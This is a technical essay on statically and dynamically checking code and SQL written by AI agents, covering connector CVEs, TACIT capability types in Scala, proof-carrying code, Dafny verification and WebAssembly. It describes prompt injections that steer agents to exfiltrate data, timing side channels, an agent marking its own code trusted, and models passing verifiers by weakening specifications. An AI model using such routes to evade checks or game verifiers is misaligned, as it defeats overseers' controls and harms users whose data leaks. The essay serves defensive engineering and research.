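A query in the closed grammar is read-only only if every function it calls is read-only. Databases also store functions that developers write, often in languages with loops and variables. PostgreSQL even lets developers write them in Python. If a query can call one of these functions, checking it brings back the problems of checking general-purpose code. The query's tree shows the function's name but not the tables it reads or changes. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) describes a system that uses SQLGlot to record every table and column in an agent's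 queries, so that the agent can't leave any out of its own account. The method worked in a trial of nine exchanges, but views, stored procedures and aliases may still defeat it.

AWS disclosed two flaws in its PostgreSQL connector in September 2026, both involving a denylist. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that the list of forbidden inputs was incomplete, so an attacker could change data in read-only mode. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the list lacked a built-in function that an ordinary `SELECT` can call to change the database's settings.

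The other gap was more serious. PostgreSQL has a statement that exports data by passing it to a program on the server. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reports that the connector could let this statement through, which allowed an attacker to run operating-system commands. The attacker didn't need an account, only a way to put the SQL into content that an authorised user's agent would process. The attack worked only on self-managed servers where the connector's database account had administrator rights or permission to run server programs. A release in June had already fixed both flaws.

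An allowlist of statements and functions would have blocked both routes, but the checker must find every function call. AI2SQL's *Your "Read-Only" Database MCP Probably Isn't*, a vendor's article, describes a connector that checked only the outermost calls in a query against its allowlist and missed the nested ones.

Triggers are another source of hidden effects. A trigger is a stored program that the database runs automatically, usually when someone writes to a table. The order-management assistant isn't allowed to write, so triggers rarely matter to it. But if the company let it add delivery notes, a permitted insertion could set off a trigger that deletes an order, and the deletion wouldn't appear in the insertion's tree. The host has to review the triggers on every table the assistant is allowed to change.

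### Recursive queries

SQL's recursive queries remove the guarantee that a query finishes. This one is harmless and runs in PostgreSQL:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE steps(n) AS (
  SELECT 27
  UNION ALL
  SELECT CASE WHEN n % 2 = 0 THEN n / 2 ELSE 3 * n + 1 END
  FROM steps
  WHERE n <> 1
)
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM steps;
```

The query starts with the number 27 and calculates each new row from the previous one, halving even numbers and tripling odd numbers and adding 1. It stops when it reaches 1. This takes 111 steps from 27, so the query returns 112, which includes the starting row. Nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture, that this process reaches 1 from every positive whole number.

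Each row could hold the entire state of a Turing machine instead of a number, with the tape stored as text, and the recursive part could calculate the next state. Recursive SQL is therefore Turing-complete, so it can carry out any computation a program can, given enough memory, and the halting proof applies to it. Unlike pure Datalog, recursive SQL can keep creating new values, so a query isn't guaranteed to stop.

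A recursive query still has to name the tables it reads, so the checks on tables and columns remain sound. The host loses only the guarantee that the query will end. If employees need recursion, for example to list a product's parts and the parts of those parts, the host can allow it with a time limit.

### Queries that cost too much

A query without recursion can be just as impractical to run. Joining five copies of a 10,000-row table without a join condition produces 10,000^5, or 10^20, rows. A database that handled a billion rows a second would need about 3,200 years. A row limit doesn't help if the query counts or sorts the result, because the database generally has to produce every row first.

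The checker can cap the number of joins and require each join to match two columns, but the amount of computation still depends on what the columns contain. If 10,000 orders and 10,000 deliveries all have the same placeholder date, joining them on that date gives 100 million rows. Wang and colleagues point out that a few values inserted into a shared column can increase the computation a query requires by orders of magnitude. Someone who can add records can therefore make an honest employee's query require far more computation, and the checker won't find anything unusual in the query's text.

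In one test, an assistant called LAMBDA joined two tables of 13.8 million rows each without a join condition, which makes about 190 trillion pairs, and stopped responding for 30 minutes. LAMBDA ran the database engine inside its Python process and had no way to cancel a single query. In tests of another assistant with four models, requests designed to cause a resource-intensive query used more than five times the normal time or tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in 8% to 32% of cases.

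Most databases can estimate how much work a query will take without running it, and *DRL* uses this feature to reject queries that would read certain large tables from beginning to end. The estimate relies on statistics about the data, so unusual values can make it badly wrong. The host therefore also needs the database to enforce a time limit while the query runs. An agent can still run thousands of queries that each finish within the limit, so the host needs a budget for the whole session too. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request to keep refining a search until nothing is missed, which gives the agent no stopping point.

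### Permitted answers that reveal forbidden facts

Suppose the company adds a payroll assistant that may return salary totals but not individual salaries. The support department has 12 employees, including the manager.

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM salaries
WHERE department = 'support';                         -- 612,000

SELECT SUM(amount) FROM salaries
WHERE department = 'support' AND role <> 'manager';   -- 540,000
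```

The manager earns 612,000 − 540,000 = 72,000 euros. Both queries obey the policy and would also pass a rule requiring each total to cover at least ten people.

The host could compare each new query with earlier ones and refuse it if the groups they cover differ by only a few people. That would stop the second query, but an attacker can calculate the same figure from three totals. Suppose the sales department's salaries add up to 900,000, and the salaries of both departments without the support manager add up to 1,440,000. Then 612,000 + 900,000 − 1,440,000 is again 72,000, the manager's salary, although no two of these groups differ by just one person.

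Wang and colleagues tested such sequences on one assistant, which revealed protected data in 16% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 28% with GPT-5.2, 32% with Gemini 3 Flash and 44% with DeepSeek-V3.2. An agent can also work out a sequence by itself. When the team gave the agent only a general goal, it revealed protected data in 4% to 40% of cases, depending on the model.

Making the answers slightly inaccurate is not enough to protect a database. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that a database which answers too many questions too accurately reveals almost all its contents. For example, a database might hold a secret yes or no for each of n employees, such as whether they earn more than 60,000 euros. An attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have a yes, and each answer is wrong by at most E.

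The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of n entries that fits all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Suppose m people have a yes in the true list but a no in the attacker's. For this group, the true count is m and the attacker's count is 0. The database's answer was within E of both, so m is at most 2E. The same argument limits mistakes in the other direction to 2E, so the attacker's list contains at most 4E errors. With 1,000 employees and answers wrong by up to 25, at least 900 entries are correct.

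Asking about every possible group in a database of 1,000 people would take 2^1000 questions. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical method that needs only about n(log n)² questions about random groups in a database of n people, and recovers nearly every entry if the error in each answer is small compared with √n. A host must therefore add substantial noise or limit the number of questions.

Differential privacy, which Nissim and others introduced in 2006, combines the two. Take any two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised method of answering, M, is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

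Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 1, adding or removing a person's record can make an answer at most 2.72 times as likely. If no salary exceeds 100,000 euros, the host can achieve this for a single total by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 141,000. In a company of 1,000 people with a total payroll of 51 million, that is an error of about 0.3%. For the 12 people in support, the noise needed to hide the manager's salary makes the total nearly useless.

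The noise in the difference between two such totals has a standard deviation of 200,000, so one subtraction reveals little about a salary of 72,000. But averaging 10,000 repetitions would reduce the standard deviation to 2,000. The ε values of successive answers add up, and the host has to stop answering when their sum reaches a fixed budget. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) cites a 2018 design that releases totals under differential privacy. The paper places such controls mainly in the database or in software in front of the database, where the generator can't switch them off.

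Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect an answer, but it doesn't hide facts about groups. An attacker can still learn that senior engineers at the company earn about 90,000 euros and conclude that a particular senior engineer probably does too.

This problem arises only when a policy lets users see totals but not the figures behind them. The order-management assistant doesn't have it within tenant 7, because the tenant's employees may see every order that goes into a total.

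### The database's own permissions

AWS recommends giving a connector a dedicated database account with only the privileges it needs, and calls this the strongest control. These permissions still hold if the checker misreads a query. For the order-management assistant, the account could read only `customers` and `orders`. It couldn't write, read server files or run server programs. Row-level security would then hide other tenants' rows.

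Making a session read-only is a weaker protection than withholding write permission, because a session may be able to change its own settings, as the flaw in AWS's connector showed, but it can't grant itself permission to write. Administrator accounts are especially unsuitable for running untrusted queries because they bypass row-level security.

Limiting what the model knows about the database also fails to restrict what it can query. *DRL* shows the model only the tables that seem relevant to the question, and its description warns operators not to confuse this with limiting the query. A model that has seen five tables can still write a query for a sixth, and the database will run it if the account has permission.

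Row-level security works only if the database can identify the tenant behind each query. Wang and colleagues found that many assistants connect through one shared account, so the database can't distinguish between users. The host can put the tenant's number in a session setting for the row filter to use, but a query that can change settings could then replace that number with another tenant's. Separate accounts for each tenant avoid this. Otherwise, the checker must reject every function and statement that changes a setting.

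Pedro and colleagues measured what each of four defences could stop, using an online bookshop with a chatbot.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Account without write permission | All changes to data | Negligible |
| Rewriting queries to use only the user's rows | Reading other users' data | 1.87 ms |
| Putting the user's data in the prompt beforehand | Reading other users' data | 0.7 ms |
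| Second model that screens query results | Both attacks through stored text | About 400 ms |

Only the second model, which does the screening, stopped an attack in which stored text made the chatbot give a false answer, such as that no jobs were available. The query itself was legitimate, so there was no reason for a checker or permissions to block it. But the screening model is also vulnerable to injection, and Pedro and colleagues regard it as a partial defence.

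Permissions also don't protect users from one another when they share a connection. Datadog showed that an attacker with minimal privileges could set the time limit on a shared connection to one millisecond, which would make other users' queries fail. Its fix closes each connection after one query. HeimdaLLM warns of a similar problem with locks. Under some settings, even a plain `SELECT` can acquire a lock that lasts until someone ends the transaction.

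Row-level security has also had flaws. Atlas lists two in PostgreSQL: CVE-2024-10976, which involved subqueries, and CVE-2025-8713, which could reveal hidden rows through the statistics the database keeps for planning queries. Atlas therefore treats the checks in front of the database as primary and the database's own controls as a backstop, while AWS ranks them the other way around. AWS's ranking seems better supported for the order-management policy, because a well-configured account enforces the clauses on tables, rows and writes without the checker, and most of the documented connector flaws were in the checks. The checker is still needed to restrict functions and joins, which ordinary permissions control only loosely or not at all.

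If an assistant is allowed to write to a database, permissions determine which tables it can change but not whether the new data makes sense. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) gave models six rules about valid data as text and tested whether they would enforce them. The models added more checks to their SQL, but the checks varied and often failed to account for several users writing at once. Only one of 60 trials used PostgreSQL's general solution, which is to make simultaneous transactions behave as if they had run one after another and retry any that conflict. A rule stored in the database applies to every write, whichever program sends it.

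## Can a general-purpose language be made checkable?

SQL is checkable partly because it leaves out most of what a programming language can do, but some requests need those missing features. An employee might ask the order-management assistant to compare last month's orders with a folder of contracts, look up each mismatch in another system and write a report. That takes loops, functions and file access. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues set out to keep these features and still check the code before it runs in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). In their system, TACIT, the generator writes programs in Scala 3, a general-purpose language related to Java, and the Scala compiler checks them.

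TACIT builds on the first section's idea of passing a script its capabilities, such as a restricted database connection. In Python, the script could always access outside resources in other ways. TACIT uses a subset of Scala in which a script can access them only through the capabilities it is given, and the compiler tracks where each capability goes.

### Capabilities in types

A type describes the values an expression can produce, such as `Int` for whole numbers. The compiler works out these types before the program runs and rejects the program if, for example, it passes text to a function that takes a number. Scala's experimental capture checking adds to each type a capture set, which lists the capabilities that a value of that type may hold. If `out` is a capability to write to one file, a logger that uses it has the type `Logger^{out}`.

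A function captures every capability that its body uses, and the arrow in its type shows which ones:

| Type | Capabilities the function may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | None (a pure function) |
| `String ->{out} Int` | Only `out` |
| `String => Int` | Any |

A program can use a pure function wherever it permits one that writes to `out`, but not the other way round.

Capture sets let a compiler check the line `handlers[kind](row)`, which looks up a function in a table and calls it. A sound checker for Python has to allow for this line calling anything in the process. In Scala, if the table has the type `Map[String, Row ->{out} Int]`, whichever function the data selects can use at most `out`. The compiler can enforce this limit without determining which function will run, because it checks each function where the code adds it to the table.

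Capture sets are over-approximations. If a function writes to `out` only in a branch that never runs, its capture set still contains `out`, so the compiler rejects some harmless programs. The over-approximation lets the compiler check each function separately against the declared types. Odersky and colleagues point out that precisely tracing function values through a whole program can take exponential time.

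The compiler can also limit how long a capability lasts. A TACIT script gets access to files by naming a directory and supplying a block of code, and the capability is valid only inside that block:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("report.txt").read()
}
```

This block tries to return a function that would read the file later. The function's type would have to mention `fs`, which doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the script.

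The compiler doesn't check the text of file paths. The TACIT library compares each complete path with the permitted directory at run time and refuses paths outside it. A script can therefore build a path from pieces, as the currency script built a column name, without gaining extra access.

### Why a pure function can't leak a secret

Suppose the assistant may run a script that calculates with the company's profit margins, but the model behind it runs on another company's servers and must never receive them. An operating-system sandbox can't enforce this rule, because the script is allowed to read the file containing the margins and to send text to the model, just not to send the margins in that text.

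TACIT wraps the contents of such a file in a type called `Classified`. In outline, the type looks like this:

```scala
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The `map` operation applies a function to the hidden value and wraps the result again. The thin arrow means that the function must be pure. The compiler accepts this script, which counts the lines in the file:

```scala
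requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val margins = readClassified("/data/secret/margins.txt")
  val lines = margins.map(text => text.count(_ == '\n'))
  println(lines)
}
```

It rejects this one:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val margins = readClassified("/data/secret/margins.txt")
  margins.map { text =>
    println(text)
    text.length
  }
}
```

Printing requires an output capability. In the second script, the function passed to `map` uses that capability, so its capture set isn't empty and the function isn't pure. The compiler reports a type error, and no part of the script runs.

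A pure function can read the secret and compute anything from it. But every operation that affects the outside world requires a capability, and the function has none. Its only output is the value it returns, which `map` wraps. Unwrapping that value requires a permission that the host hasn't given the script and that the script can't create.

The first script prints its wrapped result outside `map`, which is safe because TACIT has two output channels. The employee sees the number of lines, while the model receives only `Classified(****)`.

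This design can enforce secrecy, which a monitor watching a single run can't enforce exactly. A function inside `map` may branch on the secret, because neither branch can do anything visible. Outside `map`, the script has no unwrapped value to branch on. A value that one script wraps stays wrapped when a later script uses it, so the restriction carries over between scripts.

A function could still try to put the secret in an error message. Even dividing by zero can cause an error, so safe mode doesn't prohibit errors. TACIT instead catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary failure values, which it can wrap like any other result.

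Some tasks, such as summarising a confidential contract, require a language model to read the secret text. For these, TACIT can send the text to a second model that the host trusts, typically one running on the host's own machine, and wrap the answer.

### Safe mode

Full Scala includes features that let a programmer override the type system. A script could use them to make a function that writes files look pure. TACIT therefore compiles generated code in safe mode, a subset of the language with six restrictions:

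| Restriction | Escape it closes |
|---|---|
| No unchecked type casts or pattern matches | Relabelling a function that uses a capability as a pure one |
| No use of the `caps.unsafe` module | Using the language's own operations for bypassing capture checking |
| No `@unchecked` annotations | Switching off a compiler check at a chosen point |
| No runtime reflection | Finding a method by name while the program runs, as `getattr` does in Python |
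| Capture checking, explicit nulls and tracking of all changes to data | Hiding a capability from the types, passing `null` as a permission, or copying a secret into an outside variable |
| Only global objects and functions that are themselves safe | Calling a library that opens files or connections without a capability |

The sixth restriction addresses the problem that pandas caused for Python filters, where permission to use one library also gave access to the modules it had imported. Safe-mode code can call a library only if the library's developers compiled it in safe mode or marked it `@assumeSafe`. The compiler contains the list of permitted parts of the standard library.

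A programmer who uses `@assumeSafe` takes responsibility for code that the compiler hasn't checked. Scala's documentation gives the example of a mail function that asks the user to confirm each message. The function calls an ordinary mail library that safe-mode code couldn't call directly. If the programmer forgot the confirmation step, the compiler would still accept every script that used the function.

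### What TACIT has to trust

TACIT's threat model assumes that the model writing the code may be an attacker or may be fully cooperating with one. Everything that model writes is untrusted, as is all outside content, such as web pages and tool results. The trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, the TACIT library, the runtime that executes accepted code and, if the host uses one, the local model. TACIT is designed to limit what the generated code can do, not to stop prompt injections from influencing the model that writes it.

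Mathematical proofs support part of this trusted base. *System Capybara* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that programs in a small core language perform only the actions their types authorise. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) uses Lean to prove the safety of an extension that lets programmers rule out a whole kind of capability at once. Both proofs are about small model languages, but the host relies on the real compiler, which could contain mistakes that the models don't.

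The compiler's safe-mode checks have already needed fixes. Safe mode first appeared as an experimental feature in Scala 3.8.3 and, according to Scala's release notes, is intended for agent-generated or otherwise untrusted code. NewReleases' *github scala/scala3 3.8.3-RC2* lists the change that added safe mode and a later one that stopped safe-mode code from using `@assumeSafe`. Without the later change, as the software company VirtusLab explains, an agent could mark its own code as trusted. NewReleases' *github scala/scala3 3.8.4-RC1* lists further fixes to safe-mode checking in the next version. Such fixes are normal for a new feature, but one undiscovered flaw is enough for an adversarial generator to get past the checks.

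### Testing the protection

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a small software project with a folder of secrets, including passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. Another 11 tasks were openly malicious. In five of these the user asked for secrets outright, and in six the user made up a reason, such as being an administrator in an emergency. Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with the secrets as ordinary text.

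| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a leak, wrapped | 100% | 100% |
| Trials without a leak, ordinary text | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, wrapped | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, ordinary text | 83.3% | 88.3% |

The protection didn't reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. Sonnet did better with it, perhaps because without it the model sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection or ran out of time.

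The 131 clean trials are weaker evidence of security than they seem, because 120 of them gave the type system little to block. In those 120 injection trials, Sonnet leaked nothing even without protection, and MiniMax leaked in only three. The 11 malicious tasks were a harder test, since without protection Sonnet leaked secrets in two of them and MiniMax in eight. But with only 11 tasks, even a 24% chance of a leak in each would produce no leaks about one time in 20.

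The attacks also tried to persuade the model to reveal secrets. Nobody optimised a model to search for programs that the compiler wrongly accepts, which is what an adversarial generator would look for. The case for TACIT therefore depends mainly on the argument about pure functions and on the quality of the compiler.

The team also tested TACIT on AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt-injection attacks on agents that handle banking, office work, chat messages and travel. In 1,926 trials with two models, one injection succeeded. It planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews of the hotel the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a successful attack. TACIT's policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user, so this wasn't a flaw in the type system.

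Purity alone does not explain the AgentDojo result, because the agent's instructions for this test treat side effects inside `map` as possible and require it to place them carefully. A more likely explanation is that most of the emails, messages and web pages arrived wrapped, so the model writing the code never read the injected instructions. The agents completed between 40% and 69% of the user tasks, depending on the model and the type of work. With one model, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks, compared with 81.4% for CaMeL, a defence built on a custom interpreter.

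### Can models write code in this language?

Odersky and colleagues compared agents that wrote Scala with agents that called the same tools directly. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, three models handled airline and retail requests. Writing Scala raised the success rate in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The team attributes the gains to clearer descriptions of the data and to the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks agents to fix 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without, a difference of five problems that could easily be due to chance.

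The compiler rejected few programs in the τ²-bench tests. Between 0.32% and 7.93% of scripts needed another attempt, depending on the model and the task, and most of those succeeded after one or two retries. Compilation usually took less than a second.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same research group, had less encouraging results. It lets a running Scala program call a model to write a missing piece of its code, which the compiler then checks in place. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% this way and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, a gap of about 55 tasks that the paper's abstract describes as "on par". With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler rejected 3.2% of the code for retail tasks and 89% for telecom tasks. The two systems differ in design and used different models, so their results don't contradict each other. Together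 they suggest that any loss in performance from requiring typed code depends heavily on how well the model writes Scala.

### Permitted actions and hidden signals

TACIT doesn't check whether an answer is right, and the type system doesn't prevent the misuse of a capability that a task needs. For example, if the assistant may send email, an instruction hidden in a delivery note could cause it to send tenant 7's order list to a stranger. If the list isn't classified and the mail capability allows any address, the script passes every check. Zhao and colleagues warn that the protection is only as strict as the set of capabilities a developer grants. Eight of their 1,898 AgentDojo trials ended in a successful attack.

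A script can also leak information through how long it runs. A pure function could run for a long time if the first bit of a password is 1 and finish at once if it is 0. It would use no capability, but anyone who measured the delay would learn that bit. An agent that could do this reliably for each bit would recover a 256-bit key in 256 calls. The tests looked for secrets in the agent's output, so they wouldn't have detected this.

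The type system does not cover external commands. A host can let scripts run a few named programs, but the Scala compiler has no control over what a program such as `make` does once it has started. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend combining TACIT with a sandbox.

### The cost of adoption

The general TACIT library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and every agent can share it. Each field of work needs its own description of the available tools, which took a few hundred lines each for airlines and retail. The general library has to be written by someone who understands capture checking, an experimental feature that few people yet understand. Most companies write their agents in Python, though TACIT can work with an existing agent through the Model Context Protocol. Glama's *TACIT* describes a ready-made coding agent built on the system, which denies access by default and lets the user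 grant it temporarily.

Capture checking itself takes little compilation time. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that it accounted for less than 15% of the total when compiling Scala's standard library.

The host must also decide what to classify. VirtusLab points out that an agent becomes much less useful if it can't read or change the data it works with. If every order were classified, the assistant could still calculate totals, but the model couldn't use a surprising figure to choose what to investigate next.

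### Joe-E and other safe subsets

Joe-E, which Adrian Mettler, David Wagner and Tyler Close described in 2010, is a capability-safe subset of Java. Joe-E programs are ordinary Java programs that follow certain rules, and a checker rejects those that don't. The rules remove ambient authority, so code can open a file only if it holds an object that represents the file. A reviewer can then work out what a component might do from the objects that other code passes to it.

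Joe-E showed that a designer can get capability safety by removing features from a popular language. Safe mode also removes features, but it differs from Joe-E in what its types track. According to Odersky and colleagues, Joe-E and similar languages enforce capabilities only at runtime. A function's type doesn't show which capabilities the function holds, so `map` couldn't require a pure function. They say a language could add that guarantee either by tracking capabilities in types or by preventing functions from holding any.

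Haskell, which already separates pure functions from those with side effects, also has a restricted subset. GHC's *Safe Haskell* explains that the subset closes the loopholes in the type system so that developers can build their own sandboxes as libraries, but doesn't confine untrusted code by itself.

### Proof-carrying code

Types can express only some of the reasons a program is safe. An earlier example deleted a table only if `n * (n + 1)` was odd, which never happens. A simple checker refused this program. A checker that tracked odd and even numbers accepted it but refused a similar harmless program that relied on divisibility by three. The designer could keep adding features to the checker without ever covering every harmless program.

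Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, shifts this work to the program's author. The host publishes its policy in a formal language. The author sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the host checks the proof before running the program. For this example, the author would prove that `n * (n + 1)` is always even. A program that relied on a different fact would need a different proof, but the host could use the same proof checker.

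Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, since the checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. The host doesn't need to trust the program's author, only the proof checker and the software that works out what the proof must establish for a given program. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the host refuses the program, or the proof still fits and the altered program is safe too.

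Requiring a proof of safety doesn't get around the halting problem. The host refuses some harmless programs because nobody can find a proof that they are safe. The program that searched for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would need a proof of the conjecture before the host would run it.

The main obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs. A human programmer might spend far longer on the proof than on the program, so few would write one for a ten-line script. A language model could reduce this labour if it can write proofs as readily as code.

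### Proofs written by models

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to do this with program verifiers. A verifier takes a program and a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and tries to prove that the program meets it on every input. It usually needs hints from the author. This program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, finds the largest order amount in a list:

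```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
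    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. For any non-empty list, the result must be in the list, and no amount may exceed the result. The `invariant` lines are the hints, which give conditions that hold at the start of each loop iteration. This arrangement resembles proof-carrying code, but the trusted base is larger because the host runs a whole verifier, including a solver that searches for parts of the proof.

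In the main task, a model received only the specification and had to write the program and the hints. Training raised the success rate from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench programs held out of training, and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof. DafnyBench is a collection of verified programs written by people, and SWE-Proof uses problems from real Python projects. When training on DafnyBench used a pass or fail signal instead of the verifier's detailed reports, the success rate reached only 71.0%.

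In SWE-Proof, each proof concerns a separate program that represents the behaviour a repair should produce, so the figure doesn't mean that the models proved their repairs correct. When the agent also had to repair the project itself, 72.5% of its repairs passed the project's tests, up from 59.6% before training.

A model can also get incorrect code past the verifier. It can weaken the specification. If it deleted the second `ensures` line above, for instance, a program that returns the largest amount plus one would pass. It can also add a requirement that excludes difficult inputs, or insert a statement that the verifier accepts without proof.

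Ma and colleagues therefore kept the specification fixed and compared it with the one in each submitted program. A second check searched for statements that the verifier would accept without proof. They penalized the model more for failing either check than for submitting an honest but incomplete proof. The first check is hard to evade because it requires an exact match. The second looks for known constructs, so, like any denylist, it can miss ones that aren't on the list.

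The specifications came with the benchmarks, so the results don't show that models can write good ones. Ma and colleagues cite other research in which models wrote both the specification and the code, and produced weakened specifications. Specifications can also be long enough for a reviewer to miss a mistake. The median was 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof.

A safety policy is the easier case, because the host can write it once and apply it to every program. A person could translate the four clauses of the order-management policy into formal conditions and review them carefully. But these benchmarks mostly test whether a program computes the right result, so they don't measure how well models can prove that a script never opens a connection or reads another tenant's rows.

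Proving that an answer is right would require a new specification for every question. An employee who asks which customers ordered more than 1,000 euros' worth of goods last month hasn't said whether cancelled orders count. If the generator fills in that detail and writes the specification, a valid proof shows only that the program matches the generator's interpretation of the question. An adversarial generator could produce a specification that its harmful program satisfies.

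## How can compiled code be checked before it runs?

TACIT checks source code, so the host has to trust the compiler to translate accepted scripts correctly. The host can avoid this by checking the compiled program itself. It then doesn't matter which compiler produced the program or whether somebody edited it by hand.

The halting proof applies to compiled code too, but a checker can still help enforce a narrower rule. The rule is that a program may use only its own memory and may affect anything else only by calling functions the host supplies. WebAssembly, Native Client and eBPF each enforce a version of this rule, but they differ in what they check before the program runs and what they check while it runs.

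### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and many servers can run. Compilers for C, Rust and other languages produce programs in this format, called modules. Most instructions take their operands from a stack and put their result back on it.

An engine, the software that runs WebAssembly modules, must validate each module first. W3C's *Validation Algorithm* (2021) describes how to do this in a single pass over the instructions. The validator tracks the types of the values on the stack, but not the values themselves, and keeps a list of the blocks open at each point. According to the online edition, WebAssembly's *Validation Algorithm*, the validator records the types each block takes and returns, the height of the stack at the start of the block, and whether the rest of the block is unreachable.

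Suppose a module keeps the amounts of 100 orders at the start of its memory, four bytes each. This function returns the amount at position `i`, or 0 if there is no such position:

```wat
(func $amount (param $i i32) (result i32)
  block
    local.get $i
    i32.const 100
    i32.lt_u
    br_if 0
    i32.const 0
    return
  end
  local.get $i
  i32.const 4
  i32.mul
  i32.load)
```

The type `i32` is a 32-bit whole number. If `i` is less than 100, `br_if 0` jumps to the end of the block, and the last four instructions multiply `i` by 4 and load the number stored at that address. Otherwise the function returns 0. The validator goes through the function like this:

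| Instruction | What the validator checks | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `block` | Nothing; it opens a block that returns no value | None |
| `local.get $i` | `$i` exists | `i32` |
| `i32.const 100` | Nothing | `i32`, `i32` |
| `i32.lt_u` | The top two types are `i32` | `i32` |
| `br_if 0` | The top type is `i32` and the target is an open block | None |
| `i32.const 0` | Nothing | `i32` |
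| `return` | The top type matches the function's result | None; the rest of the block is unreachable |
| `end` | The block leaves no value behind | None |
| `local.get $i`, `i32.const 4` | `$i` exists | `i32`, `i32` |
| `i32.mul` | The top two types are `i32` | `i32` |
| `i32.load` | The module has a memory and the top type is `i32` | `i32` |
| End of function | Exactly one `i32` remains | |

If the 4 were a 64-bit constant, the multiplication would fail its check and the engine would refuse the whole module.

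A validator can check WebAssembly code in one pass because the language has no instruction that jumps to an arbitrary address. A branch can only go to the end of a block that surrounds it, or to the start if that block is a loop. The validator therefore examines every instruction that could run, and the types on the stack at each one are the same whichever path the program took to reach it.

W3C calls the algorithm sound and complete. It is complete only for the format's own typing rules, so this claim doesn't contradict the halting proof. The validator rejects a module with a type error in a branch that never runs, even though the error is harmless. Compiler developers hardly notice this restriction, since their compilers generate code that follows the rules.

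### What WebAssembly checks at run time

The validator establishes that `i32.load` receives a number, and the engine checks during the run that the number is a valid address. A module's memory is a single array of bytes, separate from the engine's memory and from the module's own instructions. The engine allows a four-byte load at address a only if a + 4 is no larger than the size of the array. Otherwise it stops the module.

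Suppose the memory has 65,536 bytes and a programmer forgets the comparison with 100. The validator would still accept the function. With `i` = 16,384, the address would be 65,536, and the engine would stop the load. With `i` = 500, the load would succeed and return whatever the module had stored at that address, perhaps part of a customer's name. The host is safe in both cases, but in the second the function returns a wrong value.

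Calls through a function table also need a check at runtime. A compiler would turn the earlier line `handlers[kind](row)` into an indirect call, which takes a position in the table and has a declared function type. The engine checks that the position exists and holds a function of that type, so the line can call only functions in that table.

No instruction opens a file or a network connection. A module can do that only through an import, a function that it declares by name and the host supplies. Every instruction therefore computes with the module's own data, uses an address that the engine has checked, or calls one of the module's own functions or one supplied by the host. Imports are capabilities in the sense of the first section, and if the engine is correct, they are the module's only access to anything outside it.

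The engine is a large part of the trusted base because it usually translates the module into machine code, and a mistake in that translation could omit a bounds check. According to WebAssembly (2019), the format can't prevent a program written in an unsafe language from corrupting its own data. A C program with a memory bug can still overwrite its own variables and then call an import with arguments that its programmer never intended. Validation also doesn't limit how long a module runs, so the host needs to enforce a time limit.

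### Native Client and the 32-byte rule

Google's Native Client applied a similar check to ordinary machine code for x86 processors, as Yee, Sehr and colleagues described in *Native Client* (2009). Machine code is harder to check because x86 instructions vary in length and a program can jump to any byte. Take these five bytes:

```
B8 F4 00 00 00
```

Read from the first byte, the bytes form one instruction that loads the number 244. If a program jumps to the second byte, the processor executes `F4`, the halt instruction. A checker that examined only the first reading would miss the halt instruction. Greg Morrisett, who wrote about enforceable policies with Hamlen and Schneider, told The Register (2011) that checking every reading was infeasible, and that the trick was to force the instructions into alignment.

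Native Client divides the code into blocks of 32 bytes, and no instruction may cross from one block into the next. Every address divisible by 32 is then the start of an instruction. If the program jumps to an address that it computes during the run, it must first clear the last five bits:

```
and %eax, 0xffffffe0
jmp *%eax
```

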